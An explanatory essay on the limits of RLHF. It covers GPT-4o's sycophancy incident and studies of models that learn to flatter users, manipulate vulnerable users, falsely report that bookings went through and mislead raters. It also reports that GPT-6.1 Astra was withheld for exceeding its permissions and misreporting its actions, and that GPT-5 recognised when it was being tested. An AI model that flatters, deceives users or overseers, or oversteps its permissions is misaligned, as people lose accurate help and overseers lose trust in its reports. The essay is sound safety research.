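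OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of users who had another version. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the new model's replies and were more likely to come back each day. But training had already rewarded the model for replies that users would mark with a thumbs-up. The test measured much the same thing, so a good result was likely whether the advice had improved or only become more flattering.

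Experienced designers then talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team had said the model felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that people noticed something wrong before the release.

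The designers went with the favourable numbers despite the unease of a few testers, a decision OpenAI later called wrong. By then, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company. The testers had no comparable figure for how often the fault occurred or how much it mattered. OpenAI also admitted that its review of general behaviour was less formal than its safety review, so no established procedure allowed objections like theirs to stop a launch.

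### Do people prefer agreement?

Anthropic's researchers had studied this risk two years earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

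To see whether human judgments encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or agreed more with the user. The researchers then fitted the formula

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}},$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that feature's effect. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the two scores split into named parts. It predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted a choice. But no single feature changed the probability by more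 than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking the most persuasive false reply from 4,096 attempts. Training a policy involves a similar search for high-scoring replies.

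Later work suggests the preference is weaker and less general than this implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They had a model grade how strongly each reply in three sets of human comparisons supported the user's claims and whether those claims were sound. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

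| Who chose the replies | Gap |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 points |
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +8.6 points |
| Raters in five countries, in a project on differing values | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets, and the gap was often, but not always, largest where agreement was appropriate. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was +23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but −2.3 among the raters in five countries. Chatbot Arena's votes are the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings because they come from people judging replies to their own messages. The contrast suggests that designers can reduce the problem by choosing different raters and changing what they ask them for.

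Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Copies that had only learned to imitate example answers scored at least 92% as high as copies that had also trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

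These results may help explain why the restored GPT-4o was still sycophantic. They don't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause of the sudden change in April, because the three open models were trained with DPO or a similar method on fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, not on approval from their users.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to OpenAI's situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new ratings. Their training method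 needs only single replies marked good or bad.

The users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on trying something risky, or an opinion on politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The policy encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. If the booking system failed, the policy told users the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rated bad news poorly.

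In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to exploit. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement they should have rejected. The policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses raters share. A user's messages, however, often reveal a good deal about that user.

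This was iterated online training, in which people judged the newest policy in every round. New judgments had corrected the reward model in Pong, where people could immediately recognise a won point. Here users approved of the harmful replies, so each round reinforced those replies, much as further judgments had reinforced copying when raters liked copied summaries.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often stayed about the same, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, they no longer differed from the original model's. The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but reduced the harm only a little, even when it made up 75% of the training mix. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the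 policy then learned to talk users out of booking.

No real people took part, and the researchers admit that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The experiment can't be used to predict how often a commercial assistant would learn such behaviour, but it shows that a small group of users can be enough to teach it, and that average scores can hide the result.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to publish fuller release notes, offer users more choice of personality, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

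The sycophancy tests appeared in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This corrects the behaviour more deeply than a system prompt can, but it again risks over-optimisation. If similar graders produced the reward and the test results, a policy could learn forms of flattery that neither grader detects.

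In October 2025, OpenAI added evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Users can now choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Outsiders can't as easily tell whether OpenAI gives more weight to long-term satisfaction. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

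Sycophancy hasn't disappeared from newer models, though measurements vary widely with the test. The 2026 paper *Playing Devil's Advocate* gave models a user's view on a philosophical question and two answers to choose from. Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) sided with the user 84% of the time and Gemma 2 (27 billion) 59.7%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the finished versions of the three open models abandoned correct answers to maths and medical questions under pressure 43% to 68% of the time.

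Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that adding a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy. Such figures depend partly on the method. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making a claim. It also warns that researchers often rely on automated judges whose ratings nobody has compared with people's own perception of sycophancy.

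### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do and didn't always report its actions accurately. The model was designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point of concern (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

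The new model was less likely to give up on a difficult task, but OpenAI decided that this didn't make up for its faults (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* doesn't name. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

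In April 2025 OpenAI had let good results elsewhere outweigh a doubt about behaviour, but this time it didn't. One difference is that it now had tests for the faults in question. It had introduced new alignment evaluations with GPT-6 Astra, and had reported that this model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If a later version did worse, the designers could see the decline in its scores without relying on a tester's impression. OpenAI was also under much more scrutiny in 2026, after several incidents with its experimental models, so the cancellation can't be credited to the lesson of GPT-4o alone.

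Fixed tests work well for known faults because designers can repeat the tests on every version, but they can't measure a fault that nobody thought to include. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 14% of samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment was being tested, and the evaluators couldn't rule out that it behaved better in tests than in ordinary use. Expert testers can notice a fault that has no name yet, as they did with GPT-4o, but they see too few conversations to find rare faults or to estimate how common a fault is.

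A/B tests cover far more conversations and are good at finding common faults that users dislike, but a fault that users like can show up as an improvement. Suppose, in an invented case, that 98% of users approve of 70% of replies under both the old and the new model. The other 2% are vulnerable, and their approval rises from 40% to 90% because the new model encourages their worst ideas. Average approval then rises from 69.4% to 70.4%, and the whole increase comes from the harmful change.

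A small test may include hardly any of the most vulnerable users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. A test on 10,000 typical users would include about seven of them. To find out how a new model affects such people, designers have to seek out their conversations and have someone other than the user judge the replies.

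## Answers that raters cannot judge unaided

Someone other than the user can usually recognise flattery. It is harder to notice that a program fails on unusual inputs, or that an argument misrepresents the plot of a long story, especially in only a few minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often paid raters miss such errors and whether RLHF makes the errors harder to notice.

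### Higher approval without better answers

The reading task used stories of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

The researchers used PPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters checked programs. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward agreed with raters' judgments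 almost as well as raters agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Raters in both groups earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

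| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

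Raters kept trying after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on stories, and they spent slightly longer on programs than before. Depending on the task, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. In general, the trained models' wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported, and their faulty programs were harder to read.

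Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing here.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found serious faults in the training when they examined the code and reran the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code had cut each story to about 480 tokens before the policy read it. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was enough to answer only about one question in eight. The reward model received none of the story. In the rerun, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

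Neither model could learn which answers were right, so training could reward an argument only for how it sounded. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward went up. The missing text therefore explains why the policy didn't improve, but it may not explain everything else that went wrong.

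The code had also cut about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human judging. The original researchers told them that withholding information from the reward model was deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either.

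The human results still show that capable people given three minutes often accept a well-argued wrong answer. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF trains models to write such answers, since most designers would give the reward model the story. Wen and colleagues' control experiment fits this reading, because when they rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled raters far less often.

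### Planting bugs to train a critic

A model might find errors that raters can't. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on what is wrong with them.

A rater who overlooks a bug can't tell that a critique has overlooked it too. To train a critic, OpenAI therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. The contractors also ran the current critic three times and tried to plant bugs that it missed at least once. OpenAI updated this critic twice during the project.

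The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each critique overall and on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, and whether it invented problems or complained about trivial ones. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trained the critic using the reward model's scores.

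Longer critiques catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. To control the balance, OpenAI had the critic generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r+\lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages that the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designers set. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with three comments and another scores 1.6 with five. At a weight of 0.1 the totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the shorter critique wins. At 0.3 they are 2.9 and 3.1, and the longer one wins. Designers can change the weight without retraining the critic, though the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

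Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own bugs. The first test resembles the critic's training, and the second probably favours people because it includes only bugs that a rater had already caught. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, far longer than Wen and colleagues' raters. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some of the programming libraries and some bugs were very hard to find.

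In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. For bugs that ChatGPT itself had made, these human-critic teams wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone, and about as complete as the critic's. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's did, but more than those of people working alone. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so the critic had found many of the problems in the final critiques.

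OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, raters looked at the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison exaggerates how much a critique helps during judging, since the 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged. But it shows that the critic can direct raters to errors in data they had already approved.

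The researchers didn't train a new ChatGPT on judgments made with the critic's help, because the experiment was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

### Checking the critic

OpenAI built CriticGPT because human judgments had become unreliable, yet CriticGPT is itself an AI component trained on human judgments. This can work because judging a critique usually takes less skill than finding the bug. A programmer who would never have noticed a mistake in line 30 can test the claim once somebody points to that line. During training the contractors had an even easier task, because they had planted the bug themselves.

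Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters agree less about a critique when there is no known bug to compare it with.

The method helps people find more faults, but it may not help with kinds of fault they couldn't recognise, because people can plant only bugs they understand. Raters can check the critic's complaints, but they get no warning about bugs it misses.

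People also make mistakes when they check a model's judgments. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose such a judge makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. At these rates, experts would catch 44 of the errors but also object to 90 correct decisions. If designers reversed every decision that an expert objected to, 146 would be wrong instead of 100. Reversing them would help only if the judge was wrong more than about 19% of the time. It would be safer to have a second person review the decisions that experts object to.

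### Small choices before the work begins

Critics help people judge finished work, but a non-expert may also have trouble saying what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to help by asking the user small questions before a model builds a website. The system divides the project into a tree of topics, such as page design or business rules, and asks the user to choose or rank a few options under each. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the remaining questions. At the end, it writes a requirements document for the programming model to follow.

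To test this, the researchers had language models describe what each of 37 real websites should contain. These descriptions served as the user's hidden wishes. The score is the share of those wishes that the finished document satisfies.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
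| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The researchers' headline figure of a 54% improvement compares the last two columns for Gemini, but ordinary conversation made Gemini's documents worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the gain from small choices was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude.

The tests in this table used language models instead of people. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert user, and another model took the expert's place and scored the documents. In a separate check on 272 questions, two human annotators gave the same answer 72% of the time, and the simulated user matched their shared answers in 68% of cases. The only real user was one hired non-expert, who worked through ten cases. That person's documents also improved as they answered more questions, but a test with one person can't show how well the method would work for others.

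Zhou and colleagues also used the user's answers as a reward. They penalized the model that asks the questions in proportion to the share of "don't care" answers, so four such answers to 20 questions gave a reward of −0.2. With simulated users, this raised the average score slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6% in one test and from 61.6% to 62.9% in another. Adding a reward from the simulated expert raised the scores to 55.9% and 65.9%.

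The smaller gain from users alone isn't surprising, because non-experts may not care about things that matter. Someone planning an online shop might dismiss a question about backups, and the model would then learn to ask about backups less often. The method also leaves open how a non-expert could tell whether the finished code does what the document requires.

### Faults that better raters could cure

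In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better methods could deal with within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which could be overcome only by something that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the boundary is soft and that better methods can ease even the fundamental problems.

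Careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters and missing information are tractable problems. In one case of missing information, OpenAI's robot hand seemed to grasp an object because raters saw it from only one angle. Casper and colleagues also count distribution shift as tractable, because designers can usually correct it with new judgments.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as a fundamental problem that people judge difficult work badly even with all the information and plenty of time. In one study it cites, people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A second fundamental problem is that RLHF gives models an incentive to win approval by misleading raters. CriticGPT, released a year later, uses RLHF itself to ease the first problem, but it works only as long as people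 can check the critic's claims.

Comparisons can also hide information that raters have, because they don't record how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues imagine one type of answer that raters always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases but at 0 in the rest because they overlook its merits. The first type wins 60% of comparisons, although the second has an average value of 4. Scores would reveal the difference, but people score answers less consistently than they choose between them.

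Experts can still judge some difficult work by current models if they have enough time. For *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours, or nearly ten hours per question, evaluating answers to 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. The best models solved only about half of the questions by the experts' standards, while human experts solved more than 90%. Yang and colleagues think human feedback may stop being informative once models reach a certain level, but the models apparently hadn't reached it on these questions.

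A language model also judged the answers, and it ranked four of the models in the same order as the experts did. But it scored the best of the four 1.32 points above the worst on a five-point scale, compared with a gap of 0.73 in the experts' scores. The study used the experts' judgments as its standard, so it can't measure how often the experts were wrong.

### When accurate raters disagree

Two raters can fully understand an answer and still disagree about whether it is good. One may want blunt criticism of a first novel, while the other thinks a beginner needs encouragement. A critic that finds factual errors can't settle that disagreement. Casper and colleagues regard it as a fundamental problem that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society.

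Training can also turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the blunt reply. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives it a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. If the two replies were equally likely at the start, the best possible policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ makes the blunt one more likely by a factor of

$$\frac{\pi(\text{blunt})}{\pi(\text{gentle})}=e^{0.85/\beta}.$$

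When $\beta$ is 1, the policy gives the two replies in the same proportions as the raters' choices, 70 to 30. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the blunt reply is about 4,800 times as likely as the other, so the 30% almost never get the reply they prefer. Hiring more raters would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not change this.

Designers could try to learn several reward functions instead of one, but they need to know who made each choice or have some other context. If 70% of choices favour the blunt reply, 70% of people may always want bluntness, or everyone may want it 70% of the time, depending on their mood. Without that extra information, the two cases produce the same data. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that choices between pairs alone can't reveal such a mixture.

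With that information, designers can model raters separately, adapt the assistant to each user, or combine preferences by a rule other than simple majority. Kirk, Bean and colleagues surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect and use feedback well when preferences and values are highly subjective.

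Adapting to each user works for matters such as tone, though it can encourage sycophancy if the assistant also adapts its factual claims. It doesn't work when everyone has to receive the same answer. If a town council asks an assistant to draft one notice about a new housing estate, residents who disagree can't each have their own version, so someone has to decide how much each view should count.

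## AI agents that train models with people's votes

In the cases so far, people chose the data and wrote the training code, even where a model judged the outputs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, gave both jobs to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Ten agents each had six days to turn the same NVIDIA model into a chat assistant. People then compared the assistants and voted, and each agent had three more days to improve its assistant with the help of the votes. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will build better AI systems, which will then build better ones still.)

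### Six days to build an assistant

The agents included GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They started from a model with about 30 billion parameters that had never learned to end an answer, so every agent had to train it to stop. NVIDIA had also turned this model into an assistant, and the researchers used NVIDIA's version as the reference.

Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one training chip) and $300 for its own model calls. All ten shared a cluster of 64 chips and had to queue for them. They were told to train the strongest model possible and that it would be judged by hidden tests and human evaluators. The instructions didn't name a benchmark or mention safety.

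The agents used familiar methods. All ten trained models on public example answers, most often those released with Tülu 3, and six then used DPO or something similar with public preference data. The agents selected the data, but people had written or judged some of it years earlier. Grok 4.7's collection, for example, included the comparisons that Anthropic had gathered for its early assistant.

The agents weren't as good at checking their own work. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its assistant answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written. On 12 public benchmarks, that assistant closed a median of only 41% of the gap between the starting model and NVIDIA's version. GPT-6 Astra's assistant did best, at 76%. But voters rated Gemini's assistant above two whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours, so using more compute didn't reliably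 help.

### Blind votes, adjusted for style

People at a research conference and on a website typed in a question and saw two anonymous answers side by side. They could vote for either one, call a tie, or say that both were bad, and they learned the models' names only after voting. The researchers discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, which left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. They also included pairs with one off-topic answer, and voters passed this check 100 times out of 102.

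Attentive voters can still share a bias. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round of voting. It won 57% of them when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. List items and bold text also helped an answer win.

To allow for this, the researchers added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(R_A-R_B)+\sum_i \gamma_i z_i.$$

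Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the models' ratings. Each $z_i$ measures how much answer A exceeds answer B in one feature (length, headings, list items or bold text). For length, the researchers first divide the difference in tokens by the total, so if A has 300 tokens and B has 100, the result is $200/400=0.5$. They then rescale this value so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference. The coefficient $\gamma_i$, which they fit to the votes, is the strength of that feature's effect.

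If two answers match in style, a model rated 100 points higher has a 64% chance of winning. In the second round of voting, the coefficient for length was 0.39. Between equally rated models, an answer with a length advantage of one unit therefore had a 60% chance of winning, the same chance a 68-point rating lead would give.

After the first six days, NVIDIA's assistant had an unadjusted rating of 1,182 and Astra's had 1,161. The adjusted ratings, which estimate what voters would have chosen if the answers had looked alike, were almost equal at 1,094 and 1,095. The adjustment can't separate padding from useful detail, so if long answers win partly because they are more complete, it removes some credit they deserve. Voters' actual choices favored NVIDIA's assistant, which won 39 of 65 comparisons to Astra's 18 when the researchers paired the two directly at the end of the second round of voting.

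### What the agents did with the votes

Each agent received between 213 and 276 comparisons that involved its own assistant. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to more than a hundred times as many prompts. Each record contained the conversation, both models' answers and the vote, but not the other model's name. The researchers didn't tell the agents what patterns to expect, so each agent had to discover the effect of length.

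The last column of the table shows how much each assistant's adjusted rating changed relative to that of NVIDIA's assistant, which took part in both rounds of voting.

| Agent | How it used the votes | Median answer length (tokens) | Change against NVIDIA's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitated preferred answers | 61 → 508 | +172 |
| Step 5 Preview | Imitated preferred answers | 326 → 322 | +98 |
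| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Did not train on them | 342 → 460 | +68 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 269 → 375 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Trained on preferred and rejected pairs | 358 → 382 | +45 |
| Grok 4.7 | Trained on preferred and rejected pairs | 454 → 401 | +10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 523 → 414 | +9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Wrote corrected answers | 519 → 305 | +6 |
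| Kimi K3 | Trained on preferred and rejected pairs | 394 → 468 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Trained on preferred and rejected pairs | 335 → 322 | −14 |

Eight of the ten assistants improved, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Imitating preferred answers looks better than training on pairs, perhaps partly because three of the four agents that imitated started with the lowest-rated assistants, which had the most room to improve.

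Reading the comparisons helped agents find faults such as incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition. Some also learned what pleases voters. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, then changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer replies. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and versions of its assistant. By the agent's own measurement, that model predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

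GPT-6 Astra made the most targeted change. It read 170 of its comparisons, wrote 76 corrected answers, and trained its assistant on these and 988 of the assistant's earlier answers. A KL penalty kept the assistant close to its previous version, and the final training took less than one GPU-hour. The assistant's benchmark result rose from 76% to 87% of the distance to NVIDIA's assistant, though two of its best individual scores fell. Its answers also became much shorter, which voters didn't reward, and its unadjusted rating fell from 21 points behind NVIDIA's to 93 behind.

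Benchmark results barely changed overall, with a median gain of 2 percentage points of that distance. These changes had no clear relation to changes in ratings. The correlation was −0.19, and with ten models, any correlation weaker than about 0.65 could be chance. MiniMax's assistant gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points on benchmarks, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs read.

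### Whether the votes deserve the credit

The experiment can't separate the votes from the extra three days of training. No agent had to spend those days without votes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. MiniMax comes closest to a control. It trained only on its own answers to public prompts and still made the third-largest gain. (It did have the comparisons in its workspace, so they may have influenced its plans.)

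When an agent lost a comparison, the records included the rival's winning answer as well as the vote, and that answer sometimes came from a stronger model. GLM-5.3 trained on 140 preferred answers, some from its own assistant and some from its opponents. An agent trained this way might have improved by copying good text, using the votes only to choose which text to copy.

Another weakness is that every change in the table is measured against NVIDIA's assistant, which joined the first round of voting only on the third day. The 95% interval for its rating in that round runs from 990 to 1,200. If the rating was 28 points too high relative to the others, every assistant's gap was overstated by 28 points, the median gain disappears, and only five agents improved. The claim that eight of ten improved is therefore fragile, though DeepSeek's gain of 172 points is too large for such an error to erase.

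A better test would give two copies of each agent the same starting assistant and the same budget. One copy would get the full records, and the other would get the same conversations with the votes removed. Both finished assistants would then compete in the same arena. Any consistent difference would come from the votes rather than from extra time or the rivals' answers. Running each agent several times would also help, since each ran only once here.

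### Agents that repair known faults

People can also steer agents that train models by giving them a test to improve on. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude work on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model and used the results to choose what to try next. They had to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving its general abilities.

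People had done much of the steering before the agents started, by identifying the faults and building the public benchmarks that measure them. They also checked the results on material that the agents hadn't optimised for. According to Anthropic, the best methods worked on withheld benchmarks, in simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked with. These results are better evidence that the methods work than a higher score on the original tests, which an agent could get by exploiting quirks in those tests.

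Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the "deception safety gap" and human researchers only 20%. The comparison is uneven because the agents repeatedly tested and revised their methods, while the human figure is based on ideas from experienced researchers. Those ideas may have done worse because they were worse, or because nobody spent days adjusting them to the same benchmarks. Finding out which would require giving people and agents the same number of attempts.

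Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results either, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the benchmarks already guided the agents by giving them a score to improve. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it trained the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so an agent of this kind would have had no such score. A later version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and describes general abilities as "largely" preserved.

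### Keeping people outside the fast loop

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that competition need not force developers to drop human oversight, even though people are slow. He expected AI systems to take over AI development one task at a time. To produce a translation program, for instance, one system can design the network and another can train it, and people then use the finished translator. Better design and training tools can help produce the next generation of tools, so progress can speed up without any single system rewriting itself.

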